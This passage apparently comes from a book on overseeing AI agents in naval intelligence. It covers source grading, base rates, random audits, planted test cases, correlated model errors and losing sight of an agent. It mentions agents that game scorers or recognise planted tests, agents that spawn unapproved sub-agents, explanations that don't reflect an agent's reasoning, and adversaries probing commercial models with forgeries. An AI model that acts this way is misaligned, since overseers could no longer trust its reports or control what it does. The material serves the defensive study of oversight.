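Wang and colleagues' program uses a blunter rule that would mark both conclusions as needing verification, because both are linked to the radar. Flagging too much is the safer error when the proposal is to open fire, but if many entries share a sensor, one fault could lead the program to flag most of the memory. They did not test conclusions with several sources.

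Many intelligence conclusions fit neither row because each source adds some support but none is decisive. Losing one source should lower the stated probability without removing the conclusion. The program can make this adjustment only if the tag records how much that source raised the probability.

All of this assumes that the links between conclusions and sources are correct. In the tests, people supplied them. If an agent writes its own links, they may be as unreliable as its other explanations of how it reached a conclusion. Separate software could instead link each conclusion to everything in the model's context at the time. This would capture every source the model had just read, but after a long search it would link each conclusion to so many sources that one bad source would cast doubt on almost every conclusion.

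Even correct links between beliefs and their sources don't capture how a false report affects what an agent looks for. Suppose a forged manifest leads an agent to spend an hour looking for signs of weapons on a freighter, and it stores twenty true facts consistent with weapons being aboard. When the forgery is discovered, the program can withdraw the manifest and any conclusion based on it. The twenty facts will remain because each has a sound source, but the agent selected them because of the forgery and never looked for evidence against it. Even a full reset of the agent's beliefs, which is one proposal for military agents, would correct this only if the agent then searched again without the manifest.

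## Rating the source and the content of a report

A provenance tag can show an officer that a claim came from one radar and one model, but not how far to trust either. The British Admiralty's naval intelligence division devised a notation for this during the Second World War, a two-character code that NATO members still use. A letter grades the source and a number grades the information, so a "possibly true" item from a completely reliable source is an A3.

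### The Admiralty code

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's past reports and on any doubts about its authenticity, trustworthiness or competence. The number depends on how the item fits with everything else the rater knows. An item rated 1 has been confirmed by independent sources, a 2 is unconfirmed but consistent with other information, and a 5 contradicts other information. F and 6 mean that the rater has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades.

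Under NATO doctrine, quoted in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024), raters should consider the source and the content "independently of each other". A source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. If a rater raises the content rating because the source has a good reputation, the reader will count that reputation twice.

Separate grades can also show when a reliable source contradicts existing records. The analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 contradicted the official target database. If someone had graded the observation B5 and sent it to the planners, they would have known that either a usually reliable analyst had made a mistake or the database was wrong, and either possibility justified an hour's work. A single middling grade would have hidden this conflict. However, the official label for a 5 is "improbable",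 and a hurried planner might have stopped reading there. Any true report that something has changed will contradict older entries, so the code tends to give such reports poor grades for content.

### How officers use the grades

In practice, raters rarely separate the source's grade from the content's. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from US Army field exercises in 1968, and Icard gives their counts. Of 695 pairs of grades, 608 (87 per cent) matched exactly, as in A1, B2 or C3, and 518 were B2. Raters never used more than half of the 36 possible combinations.

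A rater who gives a report's source and content matching grades isn't necessarily careless. Reliable sources send more true reports than unreliable ones, and a rater who knows nothing else about a claim can only rely on the source's record. But when three in four reports have the same grade, the grade hardly helps a reader choose among them.

Baker and Mace then compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The letters differed about 15 per cent of the time and the numbers about 49 per cent. Giving the officers a flow diagram of simple questions didn't help.

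These studies concern people who assign grades. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested how 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course read them. In one task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted one of a report's two grades, and they estimated the chance of each possible missing grade. Ten treated the remaining grade as uninformative about the missing one, as the doctrine implies. The other 27 expected the missing grade to be similar to the remaining one.

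In another task, the captains knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps, and they had a graded report for each, such as A3 for one and C1 for the other. Across 100 such pairs, they chose the camp whose report had the better number about three-quarters of the time. When they assigned probabilities to the grades, a drop of two letters lowered the probability about as much as a drop of one number.

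The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combinations but not on what the grades meant. "Possibly true" (grade 3) meant a 40 per cent chance to one captain and 80 per cent to another, so a reader could think a report twice as likely to be true as the rater intended. "Fairly reliable" had the same range, and even "confirmed by other sources" ranged from 70 to 100 per cent. Samet had also excluded 12 officers whose answers were incoherent, so the true confusion was probably greater.

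Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw only the codes, without reports, and rated how accurate, informative, trustworthy and usable such information would be. The analysts thought an E1 more likely to be accurate than an A5, which agrees with Samet. But when the grades were less extreme (A3 against C1, and C5 against E3), the letter and the number counted about equally. The letter counted more in ratings of trustworthiness. The public answered much as the analysts did, so training seems to make little difference to how people read the code, although only 62 per cent of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales.

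Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's captains may have relied more on the number because he gave them realistic reports to think about. The evidence that people mix the two judgments is therefore stronger than the evidence that one dominates. An officer who asks "Is this trustworthy?" may also get a different answer from one who asks "Is this accurate?"

### Proposed replacements

Samet wanted to replace the pair of grades with one number, the probability that the report is true, based on all the available information, including the source's record. "Seventy per cent" leaves less room for interpretation than "possibly true" and keeps its meaning when allies translate it. He admitted that it would be difficult to get raters to assign probabilities that match how often reports prove true.

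Icard keeps both judgments but changes their order, so that the rater first grades the claim and then raises or lowers that grade according to the source's reliability. He bases this on the finding that credibility dominates, which Kelly and colleagues have since made less certain. He also describes a simpler table that crosses three kinds of source (honest, imprecise, dishonest) with three kinds of content (true, indeterminate, false). A false statement counts as "misinformation" if the source is honest and as a lie if the source is dishonest. The table would be hard to use for an AI agent, because you can't tell from a log whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

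A single probability suits the person making the decision, but if a source such as a radar later proves faulty, nobody can work out how much of a "70 per cent" estimate came from it. Samet proposed also keeping a track record for the source and updating that record as evidence came in. He also suggested separate records for different types of information from the same source. These would help with an informant who knows the harbour but not the navy's plans, and they are even more useful for a language model.

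### When the source is a model

An agent's report has at least two sources. On the night watch, a radar supplied the return and a model classed it as a fast attack craft. The officer needs a separate grade for each, because the radar might deserve a B and the model an F, and a single letter for the whole report would hide one of them.

An agent's record can also suddenly stop being useful, because a supplier can replace the model behind the agent without changing anything on the officer's screen. An informant, by contrast, is usually the same person from one month to the next. In the rumour tests by Hu, He and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku accepted fewer than half as many rumours as Claude 3 Haiku, so a grade based on one would have been badly wrong for the other. The newer model did better in that case, but an overseer can't assume that a replacement always will.

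Under guidance reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), any source with no previous reporting must get an F, which doesn't necessarily mean the source can't be trusted. By that rule, a new version of a model should start at F. So should an old version with new instructions, a new database to search or a new type of task, because each of these can change its answers. A new display font can't change the answers, so the model can keep its existing record.

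A new version of a model need not keep its F for long, because staff can test it in a way they can't test an informant. They can give it several hundred old cases whose outcomes they know and grade it the next morning. The grade should apply only to the type of case tested. Sánchez's models did worse on the same questions when they had to search the whole archive, so a model can deserve two different grades for one set of questions. Staff also have to make sure that the old outcomes aren't in the model's training data or in a database it can search.

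If every small update produced an F, officers would see so many that they would probably start to ignore them. A headquarters could avoid this by keeping the old version in service until the new one has passed, if the supplier allows it and gives notice of changes. Without that notice, the overseer won't know that the record has expired.

An adversary can make an agent's track record a poorer guide even if the model stays the same. Human sources can be deceived too, but an enemy usually can't practise on a copy of the informant. If a military agent runs on a model that is also for sale, the enemy can buy access and try forged manifests until one works. Past reliability is then a poor guide to the next report, because the enemy has chosen a case where the agent fails. An agent with an excellent peacetime record should keep its grade for routine traffic, but its grade for material an enemy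 could have planted should stay at F until someone has tested it on such material.

### What one report is worth

The letter and the number answer different questions, and a calculation can connect them. Suppose an agent reads shipping documents and flags any ship that may be carrying prohibited cargo. One ship in a hundred on the route carries some. The agent flags 90 per cent of those ships, but it also flags 5 per cent of the innocent ones, which is its false alarm rate. For 10,000 ships, the results would on average be:

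| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited cargo | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No prohibited cargo | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The agent now flags a freighter. Of the 585 flagged ships, 90 carry prohibited cargo, so the chance that this freighter does is 90/585, or about 15 per cent.

The likelihood ratio makes the sum shorter. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 0.90/0.05 = 18. Before the report, the odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 makes them 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18/(18 + 99), again about 15 per cent.

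The report is strong evidence because it raised the probability of prohibited cargo about fifteenfold. But such cargo was so rare that the probability is still only 15 per cent, so the freighter is probably not carrying any. An officer who has heard that the agent "catches 90 per cent" could take the flag to mean a 90 per cent chance. Whether 15 per cent is enough depends on the action, because a closer look requires much less certainty than a boarding.

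The same table shows how a letter grade can mislead. The agent is right about 9,495 of the 10,000 ships, or 95 per cent. A rater who counted all its reports would reasonably call it "usually reliable", yet 85 per cent of its alarms are false. Its clean reports are far more reliable, because only about one unflagged ship in 940 carries prohibited cargo. Raters therefore need separate records for the agent's alarms and its clean reports.

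Halving the false alarms would improve the reliability of a flag much more than catching every smuggler would. If the agent flagged all the guilty ships instead of 90 per cent, the chance that a flagged freighter is smuggling would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent. If it flagged 2.5 per cent of innocent ships instead of 5, the chance would rise to 27 per cent. Deception makes a flag less reliable. Suppose a rival who wants to provoke a boarding can forge papers that get half of the innocent ships it targets flagged. For the targeted ships, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, and a flag raises the chance of smuggling from 1 per cent to less than 2.

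The starting figure matters just as much. If the navy already had good reason to put the chance at 20 per cent, the same flag would raise it to 82 per cent. But that reason has to be separate from what the agent read. If the officer suspects the freighter because of an intercepted message, and the agent flagged it because of the same message, the calculation counts the message twice. A second agent's report could also repeat the same evidence, so the officer can't simply multiply by 18 again.

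### How much a clean record proves

To do this calculation for a real agent, someone has to measure its error rates. Suppose staff pick 60 of its reports at random, check them thoroughly and find no errors. The agent's true error rate could still be about 5 per cent. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 60 reports is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.049. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, because at any higher error rate a sample with no errors would turn up less than one time in twenty.

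Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives the approximate bound. A bound of 1 per cent requires about 300 clean checks, and 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000. A single error among the 60 checks would raise the bound to nearly 8 per cent.

These figures hold only if the 60 reports came from one version of the model doing one type of task. If the supplier updates the model every month and staff can check 60 reports a month, they can never show an error rate below about 5 per cent from these checks alone, however good the agent is. The figures also require staff to choose the reports at random, since the ones quickest to check are probably also the easiest to get right.

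Testing an agent on rare events requires a different sample. If one ship in a hundred carries prohibited cargo, a random sample of 60 ships has a 55 per cent chance of including none that do. An agent that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on such a sample. Staff need ships known to have carried prohibited cargo to measure how often the agent catches it, and ships known not to have carried any to measure false alarms.

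Suppose the agent flagged 36 of 40 ships that carried prohibited cargo and 10 of 200 that did not. This gives the rates of 90 and 5 per cent used above, but each has a margin of error. The true detection rate could be from about 76 to 97 per cent, which makes little difference to the result. The false alarm rate matters much more. It could be from about 2.4 to 9 per cent, and with a detection rate of 90 per cent, a flag would mean a 27 per cent chance of prohibited cargo at the low end and a 9 per cent chance at the high end. An officer who is told the chance is 15 per cent should also be told this range.

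Getting such samples is hard because often nobody learns the truth. If the navy boards only flagged ships, it finds out which alarms were false but never discovers the cargo that the agent missed. Port inspectors could find some of that cargo by searching a few unflagged ships chosen at random.

A record can also include only reports that somebody managed to check, at the time or later. An overseer who applies it to an unverifiable report assumes that the agent is as reliable on those reports as on the ones that were checked. This is reasonable for a report about a freighter two days from a port where other freighters have been searched. The assumption is much weaker for a claim about what a boat's crew intends, because the record seldom includes such claims.

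### Auditing one report in ten

A busy headquarters can't check every report, but it can check a random sample. If an agent writes 1,000 reports a day, 20 of them false, and auditors check one in ten, each false report has a 90 per cent chance of being missed. The chance that they miss all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so they have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one.

This makes the audit useful for detecting that there are false reports, but not for removing most of them. On average, the auditors find two false reports and miss 18, which someone may already have acted on. When they find one, they should therefore use the provenance tags to look for other reports based on the same source or inference.

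The audit is also much better at detecting a common fault than a rare one. If only five reports were false, the chance of finding any would be 41 per cent, and if only one were false, it would be 10 per cent. A one-in-ten audit would probably have missed the false report about the Chinese ship. A headquarters should check every report that proposes a boarding or a strike, and use the random sample for the rest. It should exclude those mandatory checks from the error rate for routine reports, because they aren't a random selection.

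All this assumes that auditors recognise a false report when they check one. If they notice only half, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 falls from 88 to 64 per cent. An auditor who compares a report with the summary it came from, instead of with the original record, may well notice no more than half. Checking 100 reports a day properly, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 17 hours, or a full day's work for two people.

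### Questions with known answers

Staff can test the agent without waiting for the truth to emerge by planting cases whose answers they already know. They might create shipping papers for 40 fictitious freighters with prohibited cargo, mix them into the ordinary traffic and count how many the agent flags. This solves the problem of rare events, because staff can plant as many such ships as they need. They can also design cases to test a particular weakness, for example by including forged manifests or three true facts that only seem to show that arms were loaded.

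The results are meaningful only if the agent treats planted cases like real ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, adapted much of their work to a scorer they expected to read it. An agent that recognises a planted ship might search every file for it and then skip half the files for a real one. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because invented papers may be tidier than real ones, or have a registration number that matches no ship, and the model may respond differently to such text.

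Staff can make planted cases harder to recognise by starting from real ones and changing the names and dates. They should keep the list of planted cases where the agent can't read it. They can also compare the agent's error rate on planted cases with its error rate in the random audit. If the agent gets 1 per cent of planted cases wrong but 6 per cent of comparable audited reports, the planted cases are either too easy or too easy to spot, and the overseer should rely on the audit. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because both checks could miss a trick that only the enemy has thought of.

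The "known" answers can also be wrong. Baker and Mace's officers disagreed with the school about nearly half of the credibility grades, and the school may have been wrong about some of them. Questions of fact, such as whether a manifest lists a certain pump, are safer to plant than questions of judgment, such as how suspicious the pump is.

Planted cases also create a risk, because a fictitious freighter full of weapons is a false report that the headquarters has put into its own system. Someone has to stop the report before it reaches an officer who might send a boarding party. Someone also has to delete the report from the agent's memory afterwards, along with anything the agent concluded from it, or the agent may still be searching for a nonexistent ship during the next watch.

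## Redundant channels and shared errors

An officer will want a second opinion on a flagged freighter that has a 15 per cent chance of carrying prohibited cargo. If a second channel, meaning another route by which information reaches the overseer, also flags the freighter, that chance could rise to 77 per cent. The increase will be much smaller if the two channels tend to make the same mistakes.

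### What a second report adds

Suppose again that one ship in a hundred carries prohibited cargo, and that the agent flags 90 per cent of those ships and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. The navy adds a second agent with the same error rates. If a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely, their false alarms are independent, and both agents flag an innocent ship with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one time in 400. Each report multiplies the odds that a ship carries prohibited cargo by 18, so two reports raise them from 1:99 to 324:99, a 77 per cent chance. A third report raises the chance to 98.3 per cent.

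Now suppose that one-fifth of the false alarms have a shared cause. For instance, a clerk may have typed the wrong customs code, which makes an innocent cargo look prohibited to any agent that reads the papers. One innocent ship in a hundred has such a code (0.2 × 0.05), and every agent flags it. The other false alarms are still independent, so the joint false alarm rate for two agents is:

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.01 + 0.0016 = 0.0116

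This is almost five times 0.0025. For 10,000 ships, the average results are:

| Agents, all flagging the ship | Guilty ships | Innocent ships (independent errors) | Chance of cargo | Innocent ships (one-fifth shared) | Chance of cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 495 | 15% | 495 | 15% |
| Two | 81 | 25 | 77% | 115 | 41% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 98.3% | 100 | 42% |
| Four | 66 | Under 1 | 99.9% | 99 | 40% |

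The third agent adds almost nothing because it repeats the first two agents' most common error. Of the 115 innocent ships that the first two agents both flag, 99 have the wrong code and 16 were flagged by coincidence. The third agent clears 15 of those 16 but flags all 99 ships with the wrong code. It also misses 8 of the 81 guilty ships, which cancels most of the gain.

A fourth matching report slightly lowers the chance that the reports are correct. In this example, each agent overlooks real cargo one time in ten but never overlooks a wrong code, so perfect agreement among many agents is a mild sign of a shared fault.

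The one-fifth figure is invented, but a much smaller share would still matter. If only one false alarm in twenty had a shared cause, the chance after two reports would be 63 per cent instead of 77 per cent.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method assumes that separate teams make different mistakes.

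To test this assumption, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system that would decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its outputs with those of a trusted program.

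Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

The students made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot about zero. Drawing students from two universities didn't prevent this, since each shared fault that Knight and Leveson first examined appeared in programs from both.

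Even so, a second program would have helped a lot. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. So when one program failed, a second would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. It is dangerous, though, to assume that the programs fail independently, because that predicts fewer than one joint failure in a million cases for the average pair, which is too low by a factor of about 35.

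Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must almost never fail, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently.

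Agents with a 5 per cent false alarm rate are easier to test, but the test has to be large. With 200 innocent ships, a headquarters should expect 0.5 joint false alarms if the agents' errors are independent and 2.3 if one-fifth are shared. Even with shared errors, it would see no joint false alarms about one time in ten. With 2,000 ships, it should expect 5 or 23 respectively, a difference staff could hardly miss.

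### Errors that language models share

Language models have made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, and that people have begun experimenting with having models write many. A headquarters can just as easily ask five models to read the same manifest, but the models' errors overlap a lot.

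In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025; a different Kim from LEDGER's) compared models' wrong answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On the first set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33 per cent of the time. On the second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

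Switching to another company's model reduced shared errors only a little. After allowing for the models' accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that the rate of matching errors was higher for models from the same company, by about 7 percentage points in one set and 2 in the other. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies and designs. So the two best models a headquarters can get may have more errors in common than two mediocre ones.

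Products with different brand names may run on the same model. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may have changed.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because exam writers choose wrong options that look right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) instead compares shared errors with those expected by chance from each model's answering habits. On 46 hard science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude models still seemed to share some high-confidence wrong answers. All four models were wrong on six questions. But the sample is small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

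Agreement between model families seems to be some evidence of correctness, although *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* warns that it is not itself evidence. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, are both wrong on 8, and give the same wrong answer on 5 of those. They agree on 73 answers, of which 68 are right. Agreement therefore raises the chance that an answer is right from 80 to 93 per cent, though it would raise it to about 98 per cent if the models' errors were independent.

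The same example shows why measures of overlap can differ so much. Kim and colleagues would report 5 out of 8, or 63 per cent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes dividing by all the questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 5 out of 32, or 16 per cent. An overseer who sees only the first figure could conclude that a second model is nearly useless, even though in this example the two models give different answers to 27 of the 32 questions that at least one of them got wrong.

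Voting among many models can do worse than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered 98.4 per cent of the questions correctly, but the failing models on average chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. But a headquarters may not know which model is best for its own questions until it has tested them all.

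### One source counted as several

Sometimes the extra reports have no separate evidence behind them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence circulated almost a hundred reports from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who said Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that the claim had four human sources. In 2005 a presidential commission found that it had rested almost entirely on Curveball. US defence intelligence had already labelled one of the other three sources a fabricator. Curveball later admitted making the story up.

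In circular reporting, someone can also mistake their own claim for confirmation when it comes back to them in another person's report. In the coalition system, one ally's agent might flag the freighter, a second ally's agent might base its own summary on that report, and the first ally might then take the second report as support. A provenance tag would show that the second report relied on the first, but allies often refuse to name their sources. They could instead give each source a fixed code number, so readers could tell when two reports share a source without learning what it is. Some allies may reject even this, because the code numbers would reveal how few sources they have.

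### Five missile warnings

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000) think sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's infrared sensors. If so, the five warnings had one cause, and the last four added little evidence of an attack.

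Petrov's other evidence was mixed. He expected a real attack to be massive, so a report of only five missiles made a fault more likely. He also told the Danish journalist Anna Libak that his monitors did not show the trail of fire he had seen many times when the Americans launched rockets (Libak's *Nuclear War*, 2004). The missing trail was strong evidence of a fault.

Petrov told the BBC that radar operators had registered no missiles either (BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*). This may have been much weaker evidence, because ground radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites, according to Forden and colleagues. If the operators were using ground radars, they would have seen nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. A second channel's failure to detect anything counts against a claim only if the channel should have detected something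 by then.

Petrov was also suspicious because the alert was so clear. The computer rated its reliability as "highest", and the target had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. Those checks probably all used the same satellite signal, in which case passing them proved only that the signal was strong. Even so, he said thirty years later that the odds of a false alarm had seemed 50-50 to him.

Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop have someone like Petrov in mind, and contrasts him with the people who prepared to board the Chinese ship. Petrov could compare the alarm with another display and with launches he had watched before, while the boarding team had only a finished report.

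Russia's mission to the UN later disputed Petrov's importance, according to RFE/RL, saying that neither country could decide to use nuclear weapons on data from a single source or system. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Soviet Union apparently added a channel the year after the incident. Forden and colleagues describe a satellite in a different orbit that gave a second view of the missile fields, so sunlight could not mislead both satellites at once.

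### Three airspeed displays

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and moments later the standby and right displays dropped too, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The aircraft had spare probes, but the same ice could block all of them. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault causes errors in several channels at once.

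The readings did not all fail in exactly the same way. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, explains that the measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. Redundancy had partly worked, because the aircraft's systems had detected that something was wrong. But comparing the readings could not supply the true speed, so the crew had to fly without it. They did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, and their control inputs destabilised the aircraft.

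### Agreement is not truth

If several agents or ships share information, an overseer may want them at least to agree on it, even if one of them is faulty. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), worked out when this is possible. They imagined generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors, who represent faulty computers and may tell different colleagues different things.

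The procedure must ensure that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander sent.

With one commander, two lieutenants and one traitor among the three, no procedure using unsigned messages can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, and the second says the commander ordered "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. The commander may be loyal, so the first lieutenant has to attack. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant really did receive "retreat" and must obey it for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

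Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions he then has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies about the order, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three versions and reach the same decision. In general, without signed messages, agreement despite f faulty members needs at least 3f + 1 members, so two faulty members require seven.

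This limit no longer applies if the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures. The second lieutenant can no longer invent an order, because it would lack the commander's signature. Loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are.

The procedure ensures agreement on an order, even if the order is a bad one. If a radar mistakes a fishing boat for an attack craft and sends the same error to four ships, all four will record an attack craft. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method only ensures that every working computer uses the same value. For important inputs, they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars. The guarantee is still useful, because ships with different information might fire on a vessel that a neighbouring ship has identified as friendly.

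The result is harder to apply to agents' judgments. To use the formula, someone must know the maximum number of members that could be faulty at once. If seven agents run on the same model and all misread a manifest, that number is seven, and they will immediately agree on the wrong answer. Lamport and colleagues also assume that working computers given the same input produce the same output, which language models do not always do. The method is therefore better suited to agreeing on a stored radar reading than on what the vessel intends.

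The unsigned procedure also requires many messages. Its last round takes 6 with four members and up to 120 with seven. Computers in one room can easily exchange that many, but it may be too many for ships with poor radio links.

### Choosing a second channel

The best second channel is one that the most likely fault in the first can't affect. On the night watch, a second radar of the same type can give a reading in seconds and would reveal a broken receiver. But if an adversary has towed out a reflector that makes a small boat look large, the boat would probably look large on both radars. The reflector would be less likely to mislead someone using a thermal camera. However, a new sensor removes only some of the possible shared errors. If the camera's images go to the same language model, the model could still describe a smuggler's boat as an attack craft.

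Checking with a model from a different family also takes only seconds and may catch a misreading peculiar to the first model, so it is worth doing. It will not catch a forged manifest that both models accept, however, and the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that the second model will repeat many of the first model's mistakes. The officer should therefore not treat its agreement as another factor of 18.

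A human lookout with night-vision glasses might need a minute or two and may see nothing in fog, but on a clear night could notice fishing nets or bales of contraband that no radar would show. To keep this channel independent, the officer should ask "What do you see to the north-east?" rather than "Can you see the attack craft?" The second question includes the agent's conclusion, which the lookout may just repeat.

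With eight minutes before the boat arrives, the officer can ask for the camera, the second model and the lookout at the same time, but the helicopter would arrive too late. Speed matters much less for the freighter two days from port, so the coalition could wait for an aircraft to photograph the deck or ask the port of loading for its own records. In that case, a slow channel with separate evidence is more useful than several fast ones that rely on the same papers.

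### When channels disagree

Shared errors matter much less when the channels disagree. If one agent flags the freighter and the second doesn't, the chance of prohibited cargo falls from 15 per cent to about 2, whether or not one-fifth of false alarms have a shared cause. Even if they do, the second agent clears about 380 of the 495 ships that the first flagged wrongly. It also clears 9 of the 90 that the first flagged correctly, so requiring both agents to flag a ship lets through 19 in every hundred ships with prohibited cargo instead of 10.

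Adding a third agent and requiring two flags out of three raises the number of guilty ships caught from 81 to 97 out of 100, and a flagged ship still has a 40 per cent chance of carrying prohibited cargo. This assumes that the agents miss different ships. If smugglers hide some cargo so well that it fools every agent, the gain will be smaller.

Two agents with the shared fault would disagree on about 780 of the 10,000 ships, and investigating every disagreement at ten minutes each would take 130 hours. A headquarters will probably have to settle most of them by rule, and should choose the rule according to which mistake is worse. It might require both agents to flag a ship before boarding it, but only one to flag it before watching it more closely.

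Engineers have an easier choice when one response is safe whichever channel is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between two programs disconnected the system that controlled the slats and flaps, and the crew could still land safely with backup procedures. An officer facing an approaching boat has no safe response, because firing may kill innocent people and waiting may lose the ship.

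The officer can at least decide before the watch begins how the agent should settle some conflicts. The agent might rely on the lookout for the type of boat if visibility is good, and on the radar for its speed. Either way, it should store both reports so that the next officer knows a lookout saw fishing nets.

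## When the overseer loses sight of the agent

A lookout or a thermal camera gives the officer a second view of an approaching boat, but it doesn't show what the agent is doing or what it relies on. The overseer has to know both, and has lost observation of the agent when they no longer do. Suppose the coalition sends an uncrewed patrol boat, steered by an agent, to follow the suspect freighter. The agent is allowed to follow and photograph the ship without asking, but it needs an officer's approval to fire warning shots. The officer is 200 miles away and knows only what arrives over a satellite link.

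### Five ways to lose sight of an agent

The officer may stop receiving messages because an enemy has jammed the link or the boat's aerial has broken. This is the easiest loss to notice, provided the officer was expecting a message. If the agent reports only when something happens, the officer can't tell a dead link from a night when nothing happened.

Data can also arrive late. The screen still shows the boat behind the freighter, but the picture is 20 minutes old, and a ship travelling at 15 knots covers five nautical miles in that time. The officer can notice the delay only if the screen shows when the boat took each picture, because an old picture labelled with its arrival time looks current.

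Sometimes reports arrive on time but there are too many to read. If eight boats each send five reports an hour and the officer can read 20 an hour, half the reports pile up. After four hours, the officer is reading reports that arrived two hours earlier. A growing backlog is easy to see, but an officer who keeps up by skimming may not notice how much they have missed. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that logbooks could compress uneventful stretches and highlight change or ambiguity. She says the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, already does this. Such summaries save a lot of reading, but the officer then relies on the software to identify which stretches are uneventful.

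An officer can also see every turn of the boat in time to intervene and still not know why the agent made it. This is hard to notice because the agent will give a reason when asked, and that reason may not be what drove its decision. The officer could check by occasionally writing down what they expect the agent to do next. If they are often wrong, they don't know what it relies on, however clear its explanations seem.

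Finally, the agent may pass work to sub-agents. The officer sees "identity of freighter checked" and doesn't know that a sub-agent did the checking, or what instructions it had. The main agent keeps reporting normally, so the officer may never notice. To find out, someone has to compare the sub-agents running with the ones the officer approved. Richard and colleagues note that an agent can add sub-agents after testers have certified the system, so even the approved list may be out of date.

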